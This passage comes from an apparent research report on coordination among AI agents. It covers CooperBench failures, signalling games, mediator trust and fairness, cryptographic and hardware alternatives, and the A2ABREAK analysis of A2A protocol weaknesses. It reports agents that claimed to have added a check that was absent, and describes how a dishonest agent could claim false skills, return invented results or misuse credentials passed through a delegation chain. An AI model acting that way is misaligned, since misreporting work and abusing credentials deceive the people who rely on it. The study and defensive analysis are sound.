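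Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on a separate copy of the code. It can send its partner a message at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both have finished, the software merges their changes, using a small model to clean up trivial clashes such as differences in indentation, and then runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

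| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

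The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but pairs that could message did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where the agents edit from what they build. Messages helped agents coordinate where to edit. Pairs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, versus 52% for other pairs, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names. But in one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

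### Wrong beliefs, broken promises and poor messages

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if it had not. For example, one agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner announced where it would insert its code. The first agent then worked as though the partner's code would not exist.

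Another 32% involved broken promises. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the job complete, but the merged code did not contain the check. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as an agent asking "Which approach would you prefer?" and getting no answer.

None of these agents stood to gain by misleading its partner, since both fail if the merge fails. The theory of cheap talk assumes that a speaker will carry out a plan it wants to carry out, and that a listener who believes a message will act on it. These agents often did neither. Khatua and colleagues suspect this is partly because training teaches models to distrust claims they cannot check, and an agent in a separate workspace cannot check anything its partner reports. They did not test this hypothesis.

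Some successful pairs avoided the problem by agreeing on who would do what and both confirming it, dividing files by exact line ranges, or having one agent set out complete alternatives for the other to choose from. Such behaviour was rare. The researchers suggest making promises easier to check, for instance by having one agent paste the exact first line of a function that the other will need.

The comparison with a single agent overstates how much of the gap comes from poor communication, because the single agent sees both assignments and all the code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a test that could separate the effect of poor communication from the effect of having less information. It compares agents that do not know they have a partner, agents that know but cannot talk, agents that can message freely, and agents that must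 announce each change and reconcile it before continuing. In a further condition, the agent also learns what its partner has to build.

### Newer models and stricter channels

Models and the tools for sharing work have improved since those tests. In May, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun that used GPT-5.5 and let the two agents share code through git, the standard tool for tracking and merging changes. This created a new failure in which the agents copied each other's work and both submitted the same solution, with only one of the two features. When a lead agent merged the work instead, it resolved most conflicts, but its partial or broken merges caused 87% of the remaining failures.

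*Relic* (2026) compares later scores on 469 of the tasks, leaving out pairs with faults. The best published results were 59% for two equal agents sharing git and 74% for a team with a lead. Relic's own system, in which each of two equal agents owns a feature within an organised process, reached 79%. These systems may have run on different models, so a smaller check on 47 pairs, all with Claude Opus 4.6, is more informative. A single agent solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13, and Relic's two agents solved 28. The original gap therefore persisted with a newer model, and organising the two agents' work closed it, though they solved only two more pairs than one agent working alone.

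*AECP* (2026) tested another structured protocol across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, with similar results. Coding teams using the protocol scored 0.521 on average, compared with 0.471 for a single agent and about 0.41 for a team that communicated freely. They also finished 16.5% faster than the free-communication team.

However, the format of the channel is only part of the problem. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gave agents separate pieces of information and tried several ways of exchanging them. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents did best when they messaged everyone (40% success), while GPT-OSS-120B agents did best when they messaged chosen partners (20%). Shared files carried about as much information as messages to everyone but usually led to lower success rates. The agents had trouble reasoning about what they collectively knew, which a better channel does not fix.

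### A signal that every model finds natural

Agents without a conversation can sometimes still send a signal, but they need to agree on what it means. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, by Hayler and colleagues, tests this with a game called Cat and Dog. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob, who receive the same reward. Alice sees whether the animal on her side is a cat or a dog, and then does one of four things:

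- turn on a light that Bob can see, at no cost
- leave the light off, also at no cost
- remove the wall, which costs 5 and shows Bob the animal
- quit, which ends the game with a reward of 1

Bob can then guess the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5.

"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players use the same one. If each player picks a meaning at random, they earn 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of zero. Strangers should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5.

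Models often failed to coordinate on what the light meant. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any meaning was arbitrary, but to avoid the cost of removing the wall, it settled on "on means cat" as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, chose "on means dog" as the natural reading. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn anything from it.

In a later round with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual scores are noisy.

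Stronger models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 0% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 74% at its highest, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its highest setting. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, even though copies did not share a consistent meaning for the light.

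Agents that wrote programs in advance often relied on alphabetical order, which is no safer because the order can change between languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Ordinary meaning can help players coordinate when it gives them a real clue. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a card in its partner's hand. Models that chose moves directly won nearly every game by reading hints as people do, for instance by taking a hint that exactly matched a card to mean that card. But ordinary meaning can favor a different choice than the payoffs do. When one lever paid 1.01 and another bore a big red arrow, programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while programs written by Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher-paying lever.

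### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers who cannot agree on a rule for every game could agree on a short text of general principles and add it to their agents' prompts. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should ask whether an equivalent signal would have worked just as well, and whether the players' roles could be swapped.

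With this text, each of the 16 pairings of the four models averaged exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were less reliable, and the same pairings averaged about 4.3 with them.

The benefit did not carry over to every game. The table shows average scores when a model played with a copy of itself.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With the text | GPT-5.2 | With the text |
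|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 82.0 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | −8.9 | −8.4 |
| Matrix game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
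| Scrambled levers | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The ten-round games resemble Cat and Dog, but the players can learn from early rounds what a signal means and then earn 10 a round. With the text, they took the safe 5 nearly every time and earned much less than they could have. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it better than a catastrophic mismatch.

In Brittle Bridge, two agents cross a bridge that collapses, with a penalty of 1,000, if both stay on it for more than one turn. The text prevented collapses between the Grok agents, but they got stuck waiting for each other more often, because one agent has to go first and the text discourages arbitrary roles. This is another case of the splitting problem, which a rule against arbitrary choices cannot solve.

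The text also helped less when models wrote programs in advance. In Cat and Dog, it raised the average score for pairs of programs written by different models from −0.5 to 4.5. But in the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, it lowered the average from 9.5 to 7.1. Without the text, most programs already used the same alphabetical code, which was arbitrary but worked.

### Letting models write the text

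The handwritten text was only a first attempt, so the researchers also automated the search for a better one. The search starts with a pool of five short texts. At each of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 proposes a change to one of them, such as adding, removing or rewording a principle. Grok 4.1 Fast writes several programs for a game, each independently of the others, and a critic revises each program to comply with the text. The text's score is how well the revised programs do when paired with each other. A new text must first beat the version it was changed from on one of two training games, Cat and Dog or Brittle Bridge. It then stays in the pool unless another text does at least as well on both games and better on one.

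The winning text was a single sentence, about a third as long as the handwritten text. It favours actions that remain "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and discourages those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved on the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast when the model chose its moves directly, although the search had used only programs. Gains for pairs of different models were modest. Neither text raised scores in a small version of the card game Hanabi, where many failures came from mismatched assumptions about hints.

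### If only one agent has the text

No experiment in the study gave the text to just one of two partners, but the payoffs in Cat and Dog show what should happen. If only Alice has it, she removes the wall, Bob sees the animal, and they earn 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 as Alice with every partner, even without the text. If only Bob has it and Alice uses the light, his best safe option is to quit for 0.5. Giving the text to one agent therefore works well only if that agent has a safe action that does not depend on how its partner thinks.

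In the shared-pool game, a firm could lose out if only its agent has the text. The text arbitrarily assigns who claims and who yields, so an agent following it would probably yield. An agent without the text could then claim, leaving the yielding agent's firm with 2, and even an agent with the text would gain by ignoring it. The method relies on a shared reward, which all the games in the study have. Two rival firms would need to bind their agents to the text, not just add it to their prompts.

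### A lead agent or a discussion among equals

When all the agents work for one user, the designer can also put one of them in charge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this arrangement with other kinds of team and with single agents in 260 set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised team, a lead divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all agents discuss the task over several rounds. A hybrid team has a lead, but members also send each other some messages directly. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The table shows average success on four of the six benchmarks.

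| Task | One agent | Lead | Discussion | Lead and peer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 | 0.604 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.621 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 | 0.346 |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.511 |

On a fifth benchmark, which tests web research, agents that discussed the task did 9% better than a single agent, and a lead agent made almost no difference. On the sixth, which tests command-line work, a lead agent reduced success by 19%.

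How the task could be divided mattered more than who was in charge. In financial analysis, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in sequence, and a lead agent that split them up created pointless jobs, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The tests used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models will exceed that rate on more tasks.

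The study also offers mixed evidence that a lead keeps errors from spreading. By an estimate based on the agents' output, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, 7.8-fold with discussion and 4.4-fold with a lead. But this measure did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent.

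The last column of the table suggests how much a channel adds once a lead has assigned the work. Adding peer messages to a lead slightly reduced success in financial analysis, made no difference in office tasks and slightly increased success in software. The messages helped more in planning, but a single agent did far better there than any team. They also raised the overhead from 285% to 515% of a single agent's work. Once roles are settled, members mainly need to exchange details that affect each other's work, such as the parameter values that the two CooperBench agents never discussed.

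## Must a mediator be trusted, and who decides what it aims at?

Theories of mediation usually assume that the mediator does exactly what it has announced. Two firms that hand a computing pool to a real mediator face several risks. It might depart from its published plan or favour one firm over the other. It might misjudge their interests, for instance by treating an urgent job as routine. It might also leak what it knows, and B loses if A can see B's private recommendation. The same risks apply to a correlation device, although an agent can at least disobey its advice.

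### An honest device can still be unfair

Suppose a device for the shared pool publishes the rule "A claims and B yields, every time" and always follows it. Both agents will obey, because this is one of the game's two pure equilibria, worth 7 to firm A and 2 to firm B. The device's messages are truthful, it reveals no private information, and it uses the correct payoffs. Its rule and a fair coin both satisfy the obedience inequalities, so those inequalities can't be used to choose between them.

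A mediator therefore needs more than honesty to be neutral. The theory rules out some plans but leaves many others, which the two firms rank differently. Choosing among them is a bargaining problem, because both firms want an agreement but each prefers a different one.

In the shared pool, bargaining has an obvious fair outcome because the firms' positions are identical. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that in such symmetric games, every impartial rule (one that ignores which player is which) treats the players alike. The device that averages 5.25 for each firm gives both the highest total payoff and the highest payoff for the worse-off firm. When the firms differ, impartial rules can lead to different outcomes.

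### Three fair answers to one dispute

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose a format for their shared data. If both choose format X, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose format Y, each gets 2. If they choose different formats, both get 0. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs in their own example. If the firms use X together with probability p and Y together otherwise, A's average payoff is 2 + 2p and B's is 2 − p.

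| Rule | Choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Always X | 4 | 1 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off firm | Always Y | 2 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | A fair coin between X and Y | 3 | 1.5 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two firms' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Each firm would get 0 without one, so the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2.

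Designers have already given their mediators different aims. The Pareto Mediator maximises the delegators' total payoff, while Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator maximises the lowest payoff.

The first two rules also depend on the units. If firm B multiplies all its payoffs by ten, X is worth 4 and 10, and Y is worth 2 and 20. The firms' preferences are the same, but the highest total now comes from Y and the worse-off firm does best under X, so the two rules have swapped their answers. The Nash solution is still a fair coin, which is a serious advantage if the firms cannot express their payoffs in a common unit such as money.

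However, the Nash solution depends on what each firm would get if the talks failed. If A's fallback were worth 1, the solution would use X three-quarters of the time, giving A 3.5 and B 1.25. Each firm therefore has a reason to improve or exaggerate its fallback. The Nash solution can also leave one firm worse off when an outcome becomes more valuable to either firm, which never happens under the worse-off rule.

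### When two fair agents clash

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases where separately trained agents follow different fairness rules. In their tests, each learning agent worked out the joint plan that was best by its own rule, followed it, and punished a partner that seemed to cheat. One rule maximised the total payoff, and the other also penalised inequality.

In the repeated version of the format game, an agent with the first rule keeps choosing X and an agent with the second keeps choosing Y, so both get nothing. The agents don't classify each other's choices as cheating, but they have no way to respond to them.

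The other test was a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Their combined score is highest when they always collect a shared coin together, but one of them gains more from it. In a more equal arrangement, the other player sometimes takes a coin of its own. In this game the agents did mistake each other's fairness for cheating and punished it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules, pairs in which both agents maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs in which both disliked inequality scored 0.95.

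Pairs with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the two agents' rules were swapped. This is probably because each agent held the rule that favoured itself in the first arrangement and the rule that favoured its partner in the second. Firms that choose their own agents' rules are more likely to produce the low-scoring arrangement.

The researchers then built agents that accept either rule. Each one checks whether its partner is merely following a different rule and, if so, picks a rule again at random. It punishes only behavior that neither rule can explain. When one of the two agents was flexible in this way, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. When both were, it rose to 0.91.

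The drawback of accepting both rules is that an agent ends up following the rule of a partner that accepts only one. An inflexible agent avoids this but does badly against a partner that accepts only the other rule. In the format game, suppose A plays its part in an equilibrium built on X and B plays its part in one built on Y. B's equilibrium is worth 2 to A, so A cannot get more than 2 by playing something else against B's strategy. For the same reason, B cannot get more than 1. Together they get at most 3, when either format would have given them at least 4.

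### Choosing who chooses

One could give the agents a rule for choosing between fairness rules, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm, but the agents might disagree about that rule too. Mediators raise the same problem, since agents that need a mediator to coordinate also need to coordinate on which mediator to use. The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' study could vote on mediators only because the researchers had already fixed the voting and tie-breaking rules.

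Something outside the game has to end the regress, such as a law, an industry custom, a contract between the firms, or a default set by the pool's operator. Firms that choose a rule before they know whose jobs will be urgent have less reason to fight over it, because each could end up with or without urgent jobs. Choosing early will not help if one firm expects always to have the urgent jobs. Neutral stewardship of A2A does not help either, because it covers only the standard.

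A default from the operator is probably the simplest solution, but the operator may have interests of its own.

### A mediator that profits from cheating

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder and wants revenue. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

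In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the pool's operator sells tonight's capacity this way, and A bids 5 and B bids 3. A should pay 3, but the operator can claim that B bid 4.99 and charge A that much, because A cannot see B's bid. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount the customer had bid by mail on every lot. A middleman on commission can cheat similarly by quoting the buyer a higher price than the seller asked and keeping the difference.

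Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot have three attractive properties at once: a single round of sealed bids, honest bidding as every bidder's best strategy, and credibility. The proof covers auctions where only the winner pays and bidders' private valuations are independent draws from the same distribution. Each standard auction gives up one property:

- A second-price auction is quick and makes honest bidding best, but bidders have to trust the auctioneer.
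- In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to exaggerate. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.
- In an ascending auction, bidders simply stay in until the price exceeds their value, and an auctioneer who invents rival bids risks driving them away. But it takes many rounds.

Making the bids public removes the problem, because everyone can then check the result. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later auctions that use a public broadcast channel to achieve all three properties under some conditions. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that sellers with private information have further ways to cheat, and that simple public announcements can restore credibility.

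A correlation device can be rigged in the same way. Suppose the device that privately deals one of three cards secretly tells A to claim whenever it should ask both agents to yield. B still receives Yield two times in three, as promised, but A gains at B's expense, just as if A could see B's signals. B's result in any single period is consistent with an honest device, but over many periods B could notice that yielding never earns it 6. A public coin can't be rigged this way because both agents see the same signal.

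### Getting agents to report truthfully

Even an honest mediator has to learn what the agents want, and they may lie. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, study third parties that collect reports and then suggest actions. They call these mediators, but in this report's terms they are correlation devices, because agents can disobey or stay out. They distinguish strong mediators, which can verify the reports of agents that take part, from weak ones, which cannot.

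The obvious design is for the mediator to collect the agents' reports, compute an equilibrium of the resulting game and tell each agent its part. This can fail even when all agents but one are honest, because that agent might lie or stay out to shift the computation to an equilibrium that suits it better.

The solution is to limit how much any single report can influence what the others are told. Kearns and colleagues call their condition joint differential privacy. For any two reports that an agent might make, and any set of suggestions to the other agents,

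P(suggestions to the others, given one report) ≤ e^ε × P(the same suggestions, given the other report) + δ,

where ε and δ are small. The agent's own suggestion may depend on its report as much as necessary.

Under this condition the other agents behave almost the same way whatever one agent reports. If that agent is honest, its suggestion is close to its best response to their behaviour, so lying can hardly help. With a weak mediator that computes Nash equilibria, the most an agent can gain by misbehaving is

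η + U(ε + δ + β),

where U is the largest possible payoff, η is the error in the computed equilibrium, and β is the chance that the computation fails.

The method requires a large game, in which no agent has much effect on any other agent's payoff. With a strong mediator, it works in every such game. With a weak one, Kearns and colleagues prove that it works in congestion games, where payoffs depend on how many agents use each road or machine. Their mediator simulates the agents moving one at a time to the best available option, and adds noise to the counts of how many agents are using each option. For a fixed set of options, the remaining incentive to misbehave is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of agents, so halving it takes about 16 times as many agents.

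A weak mediator has to compute a Nash equilibrium because, with a correlated equilibrium, a player may gain by lying to get advice that reveals what another player will do. In the researchers' example, a mediator tells player 1 to go to the beach or the mountain at random. Player 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach and, if sociable, another 1 for meeting player 1. The mediator sends player 2 to the beach if it reports being sociable, and to wherever player 1 is not going if it reports being antisocial. A sociable player 2 that reports honestly averages 1. If it instead claims to be antisocial and does the opposite of what it is told, it always meets player 1 and averages 1.25.

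Privacy also protects the agents' secrets from one another, although the mediator's operator still sees every report. But the method does not settle whom the mediator should favour, because it reaches some equilibrium of the game without letting the designer choose which. Unless a standard assumption in computer science is wrong, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium with a good total payoff for every game. A cloud provider with thousands of client agents might be able to use the method, but two firms sharing a pool cannot, because each has a large effect on the other.

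### Dealing cards without a dealer

Two agents can replace a device that deals private recommendations by running a protocol between themselves. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use a form of encryption that lets someone add a number to an encrypted message without reading it. In outline, the firms could deal the three cards like this:

1. A encrypts both halves of every card, shuffles the cards and sends them to B.
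2. B picks a card at random, disguises which one it is, adds a secret number to its own half and returns the card.
3. A decrypts the card and reads its own recommendation. B's secret number hides the other half, which A sends back.
4. B subtracts the secret number and reads its own recommendation.

Each agent also proves that it followed the steps without revealing anything else. Neither learns the other's recommendation, and no third party is involved. The firms now have to trust that the encryption is unbreakable in practice and that their own software implements it correctly. They must also agree beforehand on which cards are in the deck, so the dispute over fairness remains.

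Once an agent has seen its recommendation, cryptography cannot stop it from quitting the protocol or from choosing whichever action benefits it most. To deter this, the other agent needs a punishment it would actually carry out. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, show that in some two-player games no protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes a variant that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

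The shared pool is a favourable case. If A breaks off, the agents can switch to the equilibrium in which B claims and A yields, which punishes A without making B worse off. But if the connection fails and each blames the other, both will claim and the pool will jam.

### Replacing a mediator in larger groups

With more agents, several may collude and others may malfunction. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) ask when a group can replace a mediator by exchanging messages, even if up to k agents deviate together for gain and up to t behave in ways the designer did not expect.

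A central difficulty is that the agents often have to pool pieces of a secret, and each would like to receive the others' pieces while withholding its own. Their solution uses repeated rounds. In each round the pieces encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise worthless, and nobody can tell which until everyone has sent its piece. An agent that withholds its piece in a worthless round ends the process with nothing. Honesty is best if

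α ≤ (value if all learn the secret − value if none do) / (highest value from cheating − value if none do).

If those values are 3 when everyone learns it, 0 when no one does and 6 for a successful cheat, then α can be at most 1/2, and the process takes about two rounds on average.

In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) work out how large n, the number of agents, has to be. The last two columns give the smallest group that can cope with one self-interested deviator and the smallest that can cope with one such deviator plus one faulty or malicious agent.

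| What the agents have | Requirement | One deviator | One deviator, one faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a way to punish | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

In the last three rows, the replacement is approximate, so an agent might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. A group that does not meet a requirement may still succeed in some games, but not in all.

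Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that relying on a public-key infrastructure, a system for confirming which cryptographic key belongs to whom, shifts trust from the mediator to whoever runs the infrastructure. They think that may still be the better choice, because groups of agents on the internet whose members keep changing may not have time to find a mediator they all trust. The results also assume that messages arrive on schedule. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, known protocols that use only private channels need more than 4(k + t) agents, instead of more than 3(k + t).

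These protocols replace a mediator that gives advice. Replacing one that acts for its clients also requires some way to bind the agents.

### Public draws and deposits

If one firm doesn't trust the other to toss a coin fairly, the two can use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. They agree beforehand that A claims on even numbers and B on odd ones. Both then have to trust the beacon instead of each other's toss, and they still average only 4.5 each.

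Deposits allow better outcomes. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) uses a game with the same payoffs as the shared pool. Each player pays a deposit into a smart contract, which draws a joint action and publishes it. The players act, and then each reports to the contract whether it is satisfied. A complaint destroys the other player's deposit, so the contract can apply the penalty without a record of who claimed the pool.

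The formula sets each firm's deposit at its highest possible payoff, minus its lowest payoff under the published advice, plus 1. If the contract always tells both firms to yield, each deposits 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. An agent that claims anyway gains 1 but loses the deposit of 2 when the other complains, so both yield and each firm gets 6. For the public coin, each deposit would be 7 − 2 + 1 = 6.

This removes the need to trust an operator or keep advice secret, but it makes a new kind of abuse possible. A firm's report never affects its own deposit, so it loses nothing by complaining falsely and could threaten to do so unless the other firm pays. Hubáček and Yeo show that a player could make such a threat binding by writing it into another smart contract. They find that a one-off game is safe from this extortion if the advice always gives both players the same payoff, as it does when both firms yield.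 The result assumes that players cannot hide their identities and that a court can punish extortion. The players also have to send their reports simultaneously, or use encryption that takes a set time to open.

### Hardware that can prove what it runs

The firms could instead keep the mediator and run it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The environment can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, so it is practical for language models.

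They matter mainly because a program in such an environment can commit to deleting what it learns. For example, a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but a seller who reveals it has nothing left to sell. The buyer's agent could inspect the information inside the sealed environment and keep it only if the sale goes through. Similarly, a mediator could learn how urgent each firm's jobs are, allocate the pool and delete the reports. An auctioneer could provably delete losing bids so that it cannot exploit them later.

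This addresses two of the firms' worries, that the mediator will depart from its plan and that it will leak information, but the firms must then trust the chip's maker and designers. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing timing and patterns of memory use. The hardware also doesn't check whether the plan is fair. It would certify a plan in which A always claims just as it would certify a fair coin toss.

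### Language models as mediators

Knowing exactly which language model is mediating is not enough to predict how it will treat each side. Most tests of such mediators involve disputes between people, or between a person and an AI.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute with roommates by talking to either a professional mediator or a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system inferred their preferences with 36% less error than the professionals. But 36.6% of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. After talking to the system, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while ratings fell by 0.36 points among students who talked to a professional. New instructions reduced the share of the system's messages with affirming content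 to 16.8%.

This is evidence of flattery, not favouritism, because the system spoke to only one party. But a mediator that privately tells each party it is right could make all of them less willing to compromise. AI agents may or may not respond to flattery as people do.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared GPT-5 with untrained human mediators in a dispute over an online purchase. The model reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that it helped the parties find larger joint gains when their priorities differed. The researchers told the model to be neutral, but every dispute had a human seller and an AI buyer, so they could not distinguish a bias towards AI parties from a bias towards buyers.

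The order of the proposals may influence AI agents more than flattery does. Aharon and colleagues found that models trying to match a partner often chose the first option in a list, so a model might favour whichever firm's proposal it reads first. Developers could test for this by giving the model the same dispute twice, swapping the firms' names and the order of their proposals the second time. If the two firms have equal claims on the pool and the same one gets the 7 both times, the model is not neutral.

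## How can a remedy become the point of failure?

Agents that coordinate through a device, a mediator or a shared standard depend on it, so its failures affect them too. A mediator may punish an honest mistake, two programs may fail to match because of one extra space, and a language model may favour the firm whose proposal it reads first. Even a well-designed remedy may be attacked, go offline, contradict another remedy, or be used by the agents against people outside the arrangement.

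### Attackers who follow every rule

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, asked what an attacker could do to A2A agents without breaking any rules of version 1.0. They assumed that everyone also follows the specification's recommendations and turns on its optional safeguards, such as signed Agent Cards, so any remaining weakness lies in the standard itself rather than in careless programming.

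Claude models turned the specification into 929 short formal statements. Of these, 283 described how an exchange moves from one stage to the next, and the models combined them into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for places where the specification has a security goal but no rule to enforce it. Five searches produced 17 candidates. An automated check discarded one, and three of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four that existing rules prevent, and found one duplicate.

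The map seems to have been necessary. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, all nine attacks it proposed broke a rule. The accuracy figures are little help in judging what the method missed, because the researchers counted only weaknesses that it had itself proposed. Its precision was 73.3%, meaning that 11 of the 15 distinct candidates were real. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, was 84.6%, which implies that the share was 100%.

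Three of the 11 weaknesses matter most for coordination. The first is that nobody checks the skills an Agent Card lists, even if the card is signed. A dishonest agent could claim expertise it lacks, receive confidential data from a client and return invented results.

The second problem is identity. When one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, each can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. If the third agent needs a login, its request travels back up the chain with no record of who made it or on whose behalf. The person asked to approve it cannot tell where it came from, and an agent in the middle could misuse credentials that pass through it.

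The third weakness involves contexts, which group related tasks so that a server can take earlier exchanges into account. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but A2A does not give contexts an owner. A client that knows the identifier of someone else's context could learn from its history or distort it. This would be serious for a device whose recommendations work only if they stay private.

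Lotfi and colleagues propose a fix for each of the three:

| Weakness | Proposed fix | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked skills | A third party vouches for a skill, and clients check this before handing over sensitive work | Clients and the third party |
| Lost identity | A signed record of the original requester and the chain travels with the task, and only the intended recipient can use the credentials | Every agent in the chain |
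| Unowned contexts | The server ties each context to its creator, who decides whether to share it | The server |

These fixes were tested in computer-checked models of the protocol. With only A2A's existing protections, each model allowed a sequence of events that violated the security goal, and adding the fix eliminated that sequence. However, vouching for an agent's skill does not guarantee how the agent will behave on a particular job.

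Two other weaknesses could stall agents even without malice. A task waiting for input or permission has no time limit, and agents that delegate to each other in a circle can wait forever.

The researchers reported the identity and context problems to A2A's maintainers. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has replied and is working with them on changes to the specification, but they do not name any fix it has adopted.

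One can object that A2A deliberately leaves such matters to developers. A server can tie contexts to their creators, and the study did not attack any running service, so it cannot show how many are exposed. Lotfi and colleagues answer that a service can then comply fully with A2A and still be unsafe. The objection is reasonable for contexts, which each server can protect by itself. It is much weaker for identity, because a record of the chain is useful only if every agent passes it on, and standards exist to provide that kind of agreement. In the meantime, two firms could write their mediator's address and signing key into their contract instead of letting their agents choose a mediator by its card.

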